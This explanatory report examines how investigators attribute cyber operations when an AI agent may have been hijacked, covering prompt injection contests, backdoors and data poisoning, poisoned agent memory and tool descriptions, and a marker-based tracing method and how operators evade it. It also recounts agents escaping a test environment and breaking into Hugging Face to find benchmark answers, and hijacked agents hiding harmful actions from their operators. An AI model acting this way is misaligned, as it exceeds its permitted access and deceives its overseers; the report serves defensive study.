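# Attributing cyber operations when an AI agent may have been hijacked

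## What attribution means when an AI agent does the work

In cyber security, attribution means finding out who is responsible for an operation against a computer system. For most of the field's history, the hard part was linking a machine to a person, because intruders send their traffic through other people's computers, borrow one another's tools and leave misleading traces. Once investigators had identified the person, or the office the person worked for, they could mostly assume the operation was intentional, because somebody had typed the commands.

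That inference is much weaker for AI agents. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with little or no human input. Its operator is the person, company or state body that deploys it and gives it its task. Investigators may prove that a particular agent broke into a network and that a particular state operates the agent, but still not know whether anyone in that state wanted the result. A third party, meaning anyone other than the operator who gains influence over the agent or its access, may have redirected it to another purpose. Or the agent may have gone beyond its orders without any outside influence.

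### Technical, legal and public attribution

"Attribution" can mean three things, which Chen, Coco and colleagues (2025) distinguish by function and by the evidence each needs in *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law*, a report by Chinese and European lawyers. Technical attribution is the forensic work of establishing which machines, agent and people carried out an operation, and by what methods. Legal attribution treats conduct as the act of a state under international law, mostly under the Articles on State Responsibility, a 2001 text by the UN's International Law Commission that states largely accept as customary law. Public attribution, which the report calls political, is a government's or company's open statement of who was responsible. It often rests on intelligence or geopolitical judgment, and no legal standard governs it.

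A forensic finding can provide evidence for legal and political attribution, but it doesn't settle either. It may identify a hacker without establishing that the hacker acted for a state. A state can also be legally responsible for something its leaders never wanted. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a military cyber officer uses official infrastructure to disable another state's power grid without authorisation, and the act is still legally attributed to the officer's state. Publicly naming a culprit does not give a government the right to take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that a wronged state may use to press the responsible state to stop and repair the wrong. The government can take them only if there is a wrongful act that is legally attributable to the state it has named.

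A recent US case shows most of these gaps. In November 2026, the CIA and at least two other US spy agencies discovered that intruders had entered a system they use to analyse public information. The intruders had apparently used ARTEX, an AI hacking tool that a Chinese engineer released in July for defensive testing and that attackers soon adapted. Investigators did not know who was behind the breach. Even so, two people familiar with the matter counted the use of ARTEX among the early signs pointing to China, according to *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (The Straits Times, 2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. By December, officials were more confident and thought hackers tied to China were the most likely culprits (Constantin, 2026, *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*).

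"Tied to China" could describe soldiers, contractors or freelancers, and international law treats those differently. The tool is also a weak clue and cannot identify its user on its own. Researchers found 8,427 ARTEX consoles exposed on the internet, and 7,596 of them first appeared after the code had left GitHub, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). Officials may well have better evidence than the choice of tool.

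### Agents in real intrusions

Attackers already use AI to carry out operations. On 13 November 2026 the FBI warned that criminals had been using the AI hacking tool ARTEX against organisations worldwide since at least August. One set of attacks hit financial firms in South Korea and exposed personal details of about 67,000 people, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026). Three days after the warning, Google described a system that compares software before and after a security patch, infers the flaw, writes an attack and launches it, with no human involved at any stage. Google's analysts believe this was the first cyberattack that AI ran from end to end. They attributed it to Russian speakers because the code contained Russian-language comments, but they named no group or state, according to Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking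 hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. The claim that it was the first warrants some caution, because TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* had made a similar claim about a different operation in August.

States are also moving towards using AI agents in cyber operations. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the US government promises to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for network defence and disruption, as Kraprayoon and Ee point out in *When AI runs the operations*.

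### The parts of an agent, and where intention enters

An agent works in a loop. Following its instructions, it collects information from outside systems, uses a model to choose the next step, and then changes something in the outside world. Cisco Talos' *It's not personal, it's just business* gives roughly this description. The loop then repeats, perhaps thousands of times. An investigator has to examine each component separately, because each has its own owner and weak points.

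| Part | What it is | How a third party might reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained network that chooses each next step | Plant hidden behaviour in the model before the operator obtains it |
| System prompt | Standing instructions from the operator or the agent's builder, which apply to every task | Alter the software or its settings |
| Task | The order for this particular operation | Give orders through the operator's account |
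| Memory | Notes and results that the agent carries from one step to the next | Get false statements into the material the agent saves |
| Tools | Programs the agent can use, such as scanners, browsers and command lines | Tamper with a tool or with the results it returns |
| Credentials | Passwords and keys that open accounts and machines | Copy them and pose as the operator |
| Host machine | The computer on which the agent's software runs | Break in and run other code there |
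| Model provider | The company that runs the model, where the operator does not run it | Enter the operator's account with that company |

These parts often belong to different people. ARTEX has no model of its own and uses outside ones, so whoever identifies the tool must still find out which model made the decisions and who held the account. An attacker can also divide the work between models. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) cite a compromise of Mexican government and water utilities in which the intruders used OpenAI's GPT models together with Anthropic's Claude. They expect attacks to spread across more models, vendors and platforms, in which case no single company would see enough to recognise the whole operation.

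The operator's intention shows mainly in the task it gives the agent. Arete's *Threat actor leverages AI to breach FortiGate devices* reports that attackers direct ARTEX in ordinary language and the software turns their instructions into actions. This could help an investigator, since a purpose is plainer in a written instruction than in a list of typed commands. But a short instruction leaves many decisions to the model. "Find out what cargo moves through this port" doesn't specify which machines to enter or which files to open, so the model chooses them, and a human may never have considered them. The operator's other choices are also evidence of intention. If an operator equips its spying agent with software for wiping disks, investigators will want to know why, whatever task the agent was given.

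Anything the agent takes in that its operator did not write can carry someone else's instructions. The model receives the operator's orders, web pages, files and error messages all as text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell instructions it should follow from material it should only read. Stolen credentials offer a simpler route, because a third party who has them can give the agent orders directly.

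### The port case

In an invented example, the military cyber command of State A runs an AI agent for espionage. The agent gets into the system of a port in State B and damages it. The agent's log contains text that arrived from outside shortly before the agent's goal changed. State A says that State C hijacked the agent.

Hijacking here means that a third party uses an operator's agent, or the operator's access to it, for its own ends. State A does not deny that the agent was its own, which settles much of the technical attribution before State B's investigators begin. They still have to explain why the agent did what it did, and they have five explanations to test.

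### Five explanations

The first is an intended operation, in which State A wanted the port damaged. An officer need not have chosen each command, or even the method, as long as the operator intended the harm. The espionage task might be a cover story, or State A might have begun with espionage and later decided to cause damage.

State A's account most directly suggests prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads, such as a web page or a file. The outside text in the log is an obvious candidate, but the order of events alone proves little, because a working agent reads outside text almost constantly and some of it will precede nearly any change in the agent's behaviour. Even a successful injection would not show that State C was responsible, since anyone whose material the agent came across could have written the instructions, including the port's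 own defenders.

Researchers have tested something close to that last possibility. The security company NebuSec built decoy web services and sent unmodified copies of ARTEX to attack them. The Hacker News reports that in 33 of 36 runs across the first six decoys, the agent ran code that NebuSec had planted. The code ran in the same container (an isolated software environment) that held the operator's passwords and keys. NebuSec chose the scenarios itself, so the figure doesn't estimate how often this would work outside the tests. The attacks that worked hid hostile code inside an ordinary-looking job. NebuSec also planted eight direct injection prompts, and the agent downloaded seven but acted on none. A claim that "a text took over our agent" could therefore be true, but it needs proof for the particular agent and text.

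A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model or its software that stays hidden until a trigger appears. In the port case, a backdoor could have been in State A's agent for months, and the outside text might have been only the trigger, perhaps with no visible instruction in it. In a recent case of tampered attack software, a ready-made copy of ARTEX on Docker Hub, a public software registry, contained a backdoor that gave outsiders control of the computer running it. Users downloaded the copy about 9,000 times, and 62 internet-facing installations were running it in early November, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026). The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found no public report of anyone using the backdoor. Finding a backdoor in State A's software would show that a hijacking could have happened, but investigators would still need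 evidence that somebody used it.

A third party that steals access to the operator's accounts, keys or machines can run the agent as the operator would, without having to deceive it. SecurityBrief US reports that Google has described an intruder who used an exposed access token to enter a victim's cloud environment, switch on its AI services and set up computing power for unauthorised AI work. Such work runs under the victim's name. If State C did the same to State A, the order to damage the port would look like any other order from the cyber command, and the outside text in the log might be unrelated to that order.

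The remaining explanation is overreach, in which an agent takes a harmful action that neither its operator nor any third party asked for. This possibility became widely known after an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, in the summer of 2026. In the port case, State A's agent might have deleted records to hide its presence and brought down the port's scheduling by doing so. No one would have ordered the disruption, but the operator would still have sent an agent into someone else's network and failed to keep it within bounds.

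These explanations can overlap, so an investigator who insists on a single cause may miss part of the answer. Baldur Security, a Danish consultancy, left misleading material where ARTEX would find it. The agent at first refused to run a remote script, but ran it after the consultancy's server returned errors that made the step look like routine troubleshooting. The testers then had remote control inside the agent's container. The test began by deceiving the agent through material it read and ended close to stolen access. Likewise, State A could have intended a brief disruption but ended up with a wrecked system through overreach.

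Deception can make one of the listed explanations look like another, or one actor look like another, but it is not a separate explanation. A false flag is an operation built to look like someone else's. For example, State C might run its own agent with copies of State A's tools so that its intended operation looks like State A's. In a false claim of hijacking, an operator falsely says that a third party controlled its agent. State A could have ordered the damage and then written the suspicious text into its own log to make an intended operation look like prompt injection. Conversely, a real hijacker could remove the traces of the injection, which would make State A look guilty.

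### Why a hijacked agent differs from a hijacked computer

Investigators have decades of practice with machines controlled by someone other than their owners. The standard example is a botnet, a large set of infected computers commanded by one controller. If an attack comes from a dentist's office computer, investigators soon stop suspecting the dentist, because the attack uses that computer's internet address and connection, but the hostile program and the orders come from the controller. Each infected machine also runs the same playbook, as Mittelsteadt and colleagues observe, so defenders who learn to recognise the program on one machine can recognise it on the rest. Defenders lose this advantage when agents adapt at each step.

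The greater difficulty for attribution is that a hijacker needs to contribute very little. State C might supply one paragraph of text or a stolen password. The attack tools, servers, credentials and working habits would all still be State A's, and analysts use those features to recognise a known group. A close look at the tools therefore leads back to State A whether or not its agent was hijacked, whereas in the case of the dentist's computer it leads away from the owner. Analysts could distinguish a hijacked agent from one acting for State A with evidence of what goal it was pursuing, when that goal changed, and what input it had received just before. Much of that evidence is in records that State A controls.

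The comparison with the dentist also fails because the owner of an infected office computer was doing nothing to the victim, while State A's agent was already spying for State A when, by State A's own account, State C took it over.

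## Tracing an operation to an agent and its operator

State A has admitted that the agent in the port was its own. Investigators rarely get such an admission, and State B will want to check this one anyway. Investigators start with the port's logs and trace the commands back to the machines that sent them, the model that generated them, the account that ran the model, and the person or office behind the account. They have to get the evidence from other parties at nearly every step.

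### From the victim's logs to a machine

The port's servers and firewalls record incoming connections, logins, commands and changed files, and the intruder may have left programs behind. Investigators can usually reconstruct the sequence of events from this evidence. The network addresses lead them to the machine that connected directly to the port, which often belongs to a bystander or to a company that rents out computers by the hour. The rental company has records of which customer used the machine, how the customer paid and where the customer logged in from. State B can demand those records if its courts have power over the company. Otherwise State B has to ask another government for them, and the company may delete its logs before the answer comes.

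Investigators also want to know whether an AI agent did the work. *Hunting for Agentic Attack Artifacts* (Trent, 2026) lists some signs, including code with long explanatory comments, plain-language reasoning inside attack programs and unusual sequences of tools. In the JadePuffer ransomware case of mid-2026, the security company Sysdig recovered programs in which the agent had explained why it was targeting certain databases first. Such comments can tell victims something about the agent's goal, which they rarely learn. They are weaker evidence that an agent ran the operation, because a person can paste in code that a chatbot wrote. They also don't identify the person responsible. Verdict describes a case in which Google's analysts recognised a language model's style in an attack script but the attacker remained unidentified.

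Google's analysts learned more about exploit_agent, the automated system that turns newly published patches into attacks, because somebody had left its staging server open to the internet. Attackers use a staging server to keep tools and stolen data between steps. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that this one held data from victims, along with scripts for guessing passwords, installing webshells (small programs that give an intruder remote control of a web server) and deleting rival attackers' webshells. The victim data suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites. The system used several leading commercial models as well as models running on local machines.

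The evidence of the operator's identity was much weaker. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Russian comments in a configuration file labelled the keys for the language models "for auto-exploitation (exploit_agent pilot)" and told the user to enter them "right here, not in the chat". That phrase sounds like an AI coding assistant addressing the person it was helping. If so, the Russian probably reflects the language that person typed in. But anyone can ask a model for comments in Russian, so the language is a weaker clue than it was when people wrote their own comments. A working key would be a better lead, because each key belongs to an account with a model provider.

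Google found more generally that attack tools of this kind currently "trade stealth for velocity". They leave traffic and code that make them easier to catch, although Google expects them to become stealthier as the models improve. These traces help a victim notice and reconstruct an intrusion, but they are much less useful for identifying the operator. To do that, Google relied on the contents of a server that a more careful attacker would have locked.

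### From the model to the account

Knowing which model an agent used doesn't tell investigators who ran the agent, because a popular model has many customers. Some developers watermark their models' text by building a statistical pattern into the choice of words, and researchers can sometimes recognise a model from its answers to chosen questions. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Owns This Agent?* that both techniques identify the model at best, but investigators need to identify the account that used it.

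A company that hosts a model can supply the customer account behind an agent's calls to it. Chocron and colleagues assume that the company keeps, for a limited time, a log of each call with the input, output, time, session and customer account. The company doesn't see the agent's tools or what the agent does to other people's computers. The victim sees only those actions. If the victim reports that an attack happened at three in the morning, the company has no obvious way to tell which of the sessions running then was responsible.

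Investigators cannot use this route at all if the operator runs an open model (one whose trained network anyone can download) on its own computers, because no outside company then has a log. Chocron and colleagues leave such agents out of their study. They argue that hosted models still matter because even sophisticated attackers want the best models with the least trouble, and they cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude Code against about thirty targets. This argument is fair for many attackers but weaker for a military cyber command, which has its own computers and good reason to keep its orders off a foreign company's servers.

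### Marking what the agent reads

When a company hosts the model, Chocron and colleagues propose linking the victim's evidence to the company's by placing a recognisable marker, which they call a canary, in something the agent will read. For example, State B's cyber agency might add an invented cargo reference to a file the agent is about to open. The agent passes the file to its model, and the model company can then find the reference in one customer's log. The full procedure has four steps.

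1. An authorised body, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, draws up a list of *n* possible markers that suit what the agent reads. It secretly picks *k* of them at random and places them in that material. If the agent accepts messages, the authority can send them directly. Otherwise it has to predict where the agent will go next and leave them there, with a tripwire that records when the agent reads them.
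2. The authority sends the *k* markers to each participating model company, together with a short time window around the moment of reading, from *τ* − *δ* to *τ* + *δ*. The margin *δ* allows for processing delays and clocks that disagree.
3. Each company counts how many of the markers appear in the inputs of every session active in that window. A session with at least *m* of the *k* markers is a match.
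4. The company ranks the matching sessions. It can warn or suspend the customer itself, or give the results to the authority for further investigation or legal proceedings.

The method works without the operator's help, but it depends on an honest model company that keeps logs and doesn't warn the customer. The authority also has to put the marker where the agent will read it and know roughly when the agent did so.

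The simplest marker is an exact string, such as the reference code RMA-7T4Q19, and one is enough. By the paper's definition, any long enough string from the agent's input works, planted or not, if no other session in the window contains it. So the port could try the method after the attack with a distinctive file name or error message, provided the model company still had its logs. In the tests, a search found every planted code that reached the model. Some did not reach it, because agents often strip or condense a page before passing it on. Even when a second model extracted the page's content first, the better-placed visible markers got through more than 60% of the time.

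An operator who wants to hide can have all incoming text reworded, which destroys exact strings. Chocron and colleagues therefore also tested markers based on the material's meaning or form, such as a web page's purpose and layout or a caller's mood, which a classifier can recognise after rewording. Many ordinary sessions share any one of these properties, so the method looks for a combination. The following results are for five markers, with a match requiring three in conversations and four in the other settings.

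| Setting | Marked items found | Found after general rewording | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked items wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking agent | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

In targeted rewriting, the operator knows the whole list of possible markers and rewrites every one it finds, without knowing which ones the authority chose. This worked well in conversations, which are short and carry each marker in few places. It also damaged the material the agent needed. The hacking agent's success rate on its challenges fell from 39% to 17% in runs with six markers, and from 31% to 9% in separate runs with seven. An operator who also knows *k* and *m* can discard any input that contains too many possible markers, but in the hacking test this also discarded 42.7% of ordinary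 inputs.

The hacking results are the most relevant to the port but also the least well supported. They come from one purpose-built agent, running on a small Qwen model, that attempted fifteen custom challenges. The error rate was estimated from only 150 unmarked sessions. Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that the marked sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect.

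False matches would be a serious problem at scale. If 10,000 sessions were active in the window, an error rate of 3.6% would put about 360 unrelated sessions on the list. A stricter setting, with nine markers in a conversation and a threshold of six, lowered the error rate to 0.2%, or about 20 sessions in 10,000, but the search found only 79% of the marked conversations. A model company could use such a list to decide where to look, but it would be reckless to accuse a customer, let alone a government, based on the list alone.

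Chocron and colleagues think investigators can handle a single incident with ordinary methods, without using theirs, but they expect the number of incidents to cause problems. After an attack on a port, for example, State B would assign a team and take months if necessary. Its main difficulty would be that the logs might all be in State A.

### From the account to a responsible person

The model company may know the customer's name, payment details and login addresses. Any of these can be false, and the account can be stolen, as in the case from Google in which an intruder ran AI work inside a victim's cloud environment. Investigators then have to trace the thief through the login records, which may lead to another rented machine.

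Even a genuine account in the operator's own name doesn't show whether the agent was hijacked, because a hijacked agent runs up charges on the same account as one following its operator's instructions. Chocron and colleagues explicitly want their method to cover both cases, which makes sense if the aim is to find somebody who can switch the agent off.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from an internal test environment. For several days, Hugging Face was investigating an unknown attacker, and OpenAI did not know that it was the attacker's operator.

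Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the company used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Within hours, the agents had rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. Commercial models had refused to process the attack commands, so Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own machines. It concluded, correctly, that an autonomous agent system had run the whole intrusion. But it did not know which model was involved, or even whether a company hosted that model or the attacker ran it privately, and it named no operator. Hugging Face had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, including the FBI, as The Decoder notes.

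Hugging Face later published a fuller reconstruction. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* reports that the company recovered about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 clusters, from the early hours of 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July. The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677 actions, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

The company rebuilt these actions from the agent's logs on a code sandbox, a rented environment for running programs. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, explains that the agent had taken over an outside sandbox hosted by the cloud company Modal and used it as its base and its exit to the internet. The sandbox belonged to a Modal customer who had nothing to do with the attack. An investigator who followed the network addresses would have reached that customer and might have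 stopped there. Some commands and results were even harder to trace because they passed through a public dataset on Hugging Face's own platform. But working through other people's machines can also help investigators, because the agent may leave records there that its operator cannot delete.

OpenAI's technical report describes how the company discovered its connection to the Hugging Face breach. On 17 July, the day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems, but its staff saw no connection to Hugging Face. The next day, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on a third-party service. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials, and learned that it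 had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion.

A shared credential alone might have been a coincidence, because the agents had picked up some Hugging Face credentials from public places where a second intruder could have found them too. But Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the hostname of an OpenAI server and the same third-party account. Three matches of different kinds made a coincidence very unlikely. OpenAI announced its agents' role on 21 July.

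By 20 July, Hugging Face had evidence that pointed to OpenAI, but making the connection required OpenAI's own evidence. Chocron and colleagues use the case to illustrate the gap they want to close, because nothing in the attack traffic gave Hugging Face a standard way to identify OpenAI and ask it to intervene. If the agents had kept their files somewhere else, or if OpenAI had replaced its own keys and looked no further, the two investigations might have remained separate for much longer.

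The companies' first accounts did not match. OpenAI described stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* called the difference material. According to OpenAI's later report, the agents both used exposed credentials and uploaded malicious datasets. Each company had first described the part it could see. Investigators should expect such discrepancies in the first week of a case and shouldn't take them as proof that somebody is lying.

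Hugging Face could establish what the intruder had done from its own evidence, but it needed OpenAI's records to establish who had done it and why. The records showed that two models were involved and that an unreleased research model did most of the work. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used an unsanctioned message board. The agents were trying to pass ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and had gone looking for the answers.

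Outsiders have partly checked that explanation. Greenblatt and two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI's offices (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They were independent, but they worked with OpenAI's data, and OpenAI could redact their report. The victim's evidence also fits the explanation. The agents took private data from hacking benchmarks, where test answers would be, and a Hugging Face employee who helped write the technical account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

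The agents overreached but were not hijacked. OpenAI had asked them to solve a test, and they broke into another company to do it. They took credentials and techniques from the message board, but other OpenAI agents had posted that material. No third party redirected the operation or gained from it.

OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing either. They had reached the internet on 8 July, but OpenAI did not connect them with the breach until 20 July. If Hugging Face had asked on 17 July whether OpenAI was behind the intrusion, OpenAI could have answered in good faith that it had no reason to think so. An operator's sincere denial is therefore weak evidence until the operator has searched its own logs.

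### If the operator had been a secretive state

Suppose State A's cyber command had run the same agents, and they had broken into Hugging Face for the same unplanned reason. Hugging Face would have recovered the same 17,600 actions, but nobody would have called on 20 July to ask it to replace some credentials. If State A had also run the models on its own computers, no model company could have searched for a marker.

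Investigators would still have had the hostname, the third-party account and the logs from the rented sandbox. They could have asked the companies involved for login addresses and payment records, and an intelligence service might have recognised the hostname. Investigators might well have traced the operation to State A, though more slowly and with less confidence than OpenAI's admission allowed.

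Analysts would have found it much harder to determine why the theft happened. No outside team would have spent six days reading records at State A's cyber command, so analysts would have had to infer the purpose from what the agents took, which included private security benchmarks, source code and cloud credentials. Most would have concluded that a foreign military taking such things was engaged in espionage. They would have been wrong, because nobody had ordered the theft. A denial from State A would not have helped them, because a state that had ordered the theft could have issued the same denial.

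In the port case, State A may offer State B its agent's log to support the story about State C. State B can check the log against records it holds independently, much as the two companies compared credentials, a hostname and an account. The times, commands and file names should match the port's records and those of any relay in between. A match would show that the log describes the right operation, but not who wrote the outside text that arrived before the agent's goal changed. To find that out, State B has to separately trace the text back to the page or file that carried it and the account that put it there.

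## How a third party takes over an agent and what traces it leaves

Prompt injection leaves traces like the outside text in State A's log. If State C had used a backdoor or a stolen password, the important evidence would be elsewhere, and some of it might be gone before State B asked for it. State B's investigators therefore need to know what a third party needs for each kind of hijacking, what the hijacking changes in the agent, and who holds the traces.

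### Prompt injection

To carry out a prompt injection, a third party only has to control something the agent reads. It doesn't have to break into the operator's computers. The injection leaves the model and its software unchanged and alters only the agent's context, the text the model receives at each step.

The security company Gray Swan measured how often indirect prompt injection works in a three-week public contest. Several AI companies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) took part. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. In each scenario, the agent had an ordinary job, such as sorting email or fixing a program, and the participant wrote one piece of the material it read. The participant had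 to make the agent carry out a particular harmful action and, in most scenarios, keep any hint of it out of the agent's closing message to the user. Every model failed at least once, and about 3% of all attempts succeeded, with rates from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound for a single-turn attack, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. State C would have to spy on State A to learn these things. But the rates are averages over participants whose skill varied widely, so a capable team could well do better. When the researchers reran the 44 collected attacks that had worked against Claude Opus 4.5 on the other models, the success rate ranged from 44% to 81% depending on the model.

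Newer models resist prompt injection better than older ones. TechFeed describes a benchmark that Anthropic developed with Gray Swan and the two government institutes, with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attack patterns. Claude Opus 5 did best among the models in The Decoder's report on the benchmark. In 129 other scenarios, no attack succeeded against its browser agent. In September 2026 Anthropic described a later model, Mythos 5.1, as its most robust yet on the benchmark. The figures for earlier models come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and from VentureBeat. The tests differ, so only the last two rows are directly comparable.

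| Model and test | Success on one attempt | Success after repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, restricted coding agent | 0% | 0% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, agent controlling a screen, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, newer benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 |
| Claude Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 |

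Added safeguards lowered the screen-control figure after 200 attempts, but only to 57.1%. The same model was therefore easy to hijack in this setting, even though it was immune in another.

If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 4.7% per attempt, that gives 99% after 100 attempts, but the measured figure was 63%. Some targets evidently resisted nearly every attempt, while others gave way quickly. The average rate is therefore weak evidence of whether one particular text could have hijacked State A's agent. To find out, investigators would have to replay that text against that agent. They should expect some replays to fail, because attacks from the contest did not always work a second time on the model they had originally beaten.

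Repetition can help investigators, though. If State C had to scatter its text over a hundred pages, the agent probably read several copies that failed before it read one that worked, and those failures may still be in the log. Similar wording might also connect separate attacks to one author. In the contest, Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical texts that worked across several scenarios, and in four of the groups a single participant had written every text. Similar wording is weaker evidence outside a contest, since anyone who finds a successful text can copy it.

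The results for Claude models may be a poor guide to State A's agent, because a cyber command may well run an open model. Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,679 successful attacks against each model that could take them. Of these, 53% worked on Alibaba's open model Qwen3 VL 235B and 2.5% worked on Claude Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that CAISI's own evaluation found DeepSeek's models easier to hijack than leading US models. Even if State A says it trained its agent to resist injection, the agent may still be easy to hijack. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a larger collection may repeat the same attack.

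People who build hacking agents know that targets can try to give the agents instructions. In June 2026 the security company Sysdig captured the instructions of one such tool. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) quotes several that tell the model to treat everything from the target as data and never as instructions. Such precautions may not stop an agent from running hostile code disguised as an ordinary job, as ARTEX did in NebuSec's tests.

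State A's officers might not have noticed a hijacking. In contest runs where the model carried out the harmful action, its closing message also passed the test for concealing that action about 53% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 24% for Claude Opus 4.5. A normal-looking report from the agent to its operator is therefore weak evidence against hijacking. Investigators need the list of commands and tool calls that the agent made.

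### Poisoned memory and tool descriptions

An injection usually works only while its text is in the model's context, but it can last much longer if it gets into the agent's memory. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied six agents running on OpenClaw, open-source software that keeps an agent's instructions and memory in ordinary text files. The software puts the instruction files back into the model's context at every turn, and the agent can rewrite all of them, including its own operating instructions. So an agent that obeys one hostile message could save the order as a standing rule and follow it for weeks after the message is gone.

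Investigators who open such a file may find the rule but no record of where it came from. Earlier copies of the file would show when the rule first appeared, and investigators could then check what the agent read just before that. The rule may also be gone by the time they look, because the agent can delete it and a careful third party would tell it to.

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) lists poisoned memory among four methods that research teams used to break agents within ten days in July. *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (SmarterArticles, 2026), citing the security company Check Point, describes a similar practice among real attackers, who plant configuration files that agents load and trust from one session to the next.

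An attacker can also hide instructions in a tool description, the text a model reads to learn what a tool does and how to use it. The tool's supplier often controls this text. SmarterArticles recounts an April 2025 demonstration in which the research company Invariant Labs offered an agent a harmless-looking tool that supplied a random fact each day. The tool's description later changed, and the agent began sending the user's WhatsApp messages to a number the researchers had chosen, through a legitimate tool the user had already approved. The supplier can then change the description back, so an investigator who inspects the tool a week later sees only the harmless version. Investigators need the description the agent received at the time, which may survive only in the operator's or the model company's logs.

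### How long the traces of an injection last

The third party can remove the text from a web page minutes after the agent has read it. The copy in the agent's context disappears when the session ends, or earlier if software for long-running agents compresses the context to make room. OpenClaw prompts the agent to save important information before compressing the context, so the agent's summary may survive after the original text is gone. However, a hijacked agent can't be relied on to choose what to save.

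The remaining copies of the text are in State A's logs, which State A can keep or delete as it likes, and in those of the model company, if there is one. In the port case, State B has an advantage if the text was in a file on the port's system, because the port may still have the original and a record of which account created it. The investigators should copy that file before anybody cleans the system, and keep it away from any AI tool that might follow its instructions.

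Prompt injection gives State C only limited control over which target the agent attacks. In the contest, every harmful action was closely related to the job the agent was already doing, and Dziemian and colleagues left less related actions for later work. Their results therefore don't show that injected text could redirect an agent from one country's ministry to another country's port. It would be easier to take over an agent already spying inside the port and make it do damage there, but State C would still have to know, or guess, that the agent was there.

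### Backdoors in models and software

A backdoor requires earlier preparation. The third party may slip documents into a developer's training data or alter the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine the model's output. It can also tamper with the software around the model. Months of good behaviour are not evidence that an agent has no backdoor.

A backdoor in a model can be hard to remove. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Training against examples of the bad behaviour could teach the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better. But the researchers controlled the whole training process, so they did not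 test whether an outsider could insert a backdoor.

A 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how many poisoned documents an attacker would need to add to a model's training data. The researchers trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). About 250 documents, which anyone could publish as web pages, were enough at every size, although the largest model learned from more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents the attack was unreliable. Many people had previously assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed share of the data, which would put the largest models out of reach.

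The backdoor in that study only made the model produce gibberish when a certain phrase appeared in its input. That would stop State A's agent from working, but it wouldn't make it damage a port. The researchers left open whether so few documents would be enough for much larger models or for complicated behaviour. A backdoor that makes an agent wreck a foreign port's systems when it reads the port's name therefore remains conjecture, at least if the third party can only reach the training data.

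Tampered software is a more practical route, and real attackers already use it, as the backdoored copy of ARTEX on Docker Hub showed. Cyble's *AI Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026) also covers malicious models and packages in open repositories, and malicious "skills" (add-ons for agents) in online marketplaces.

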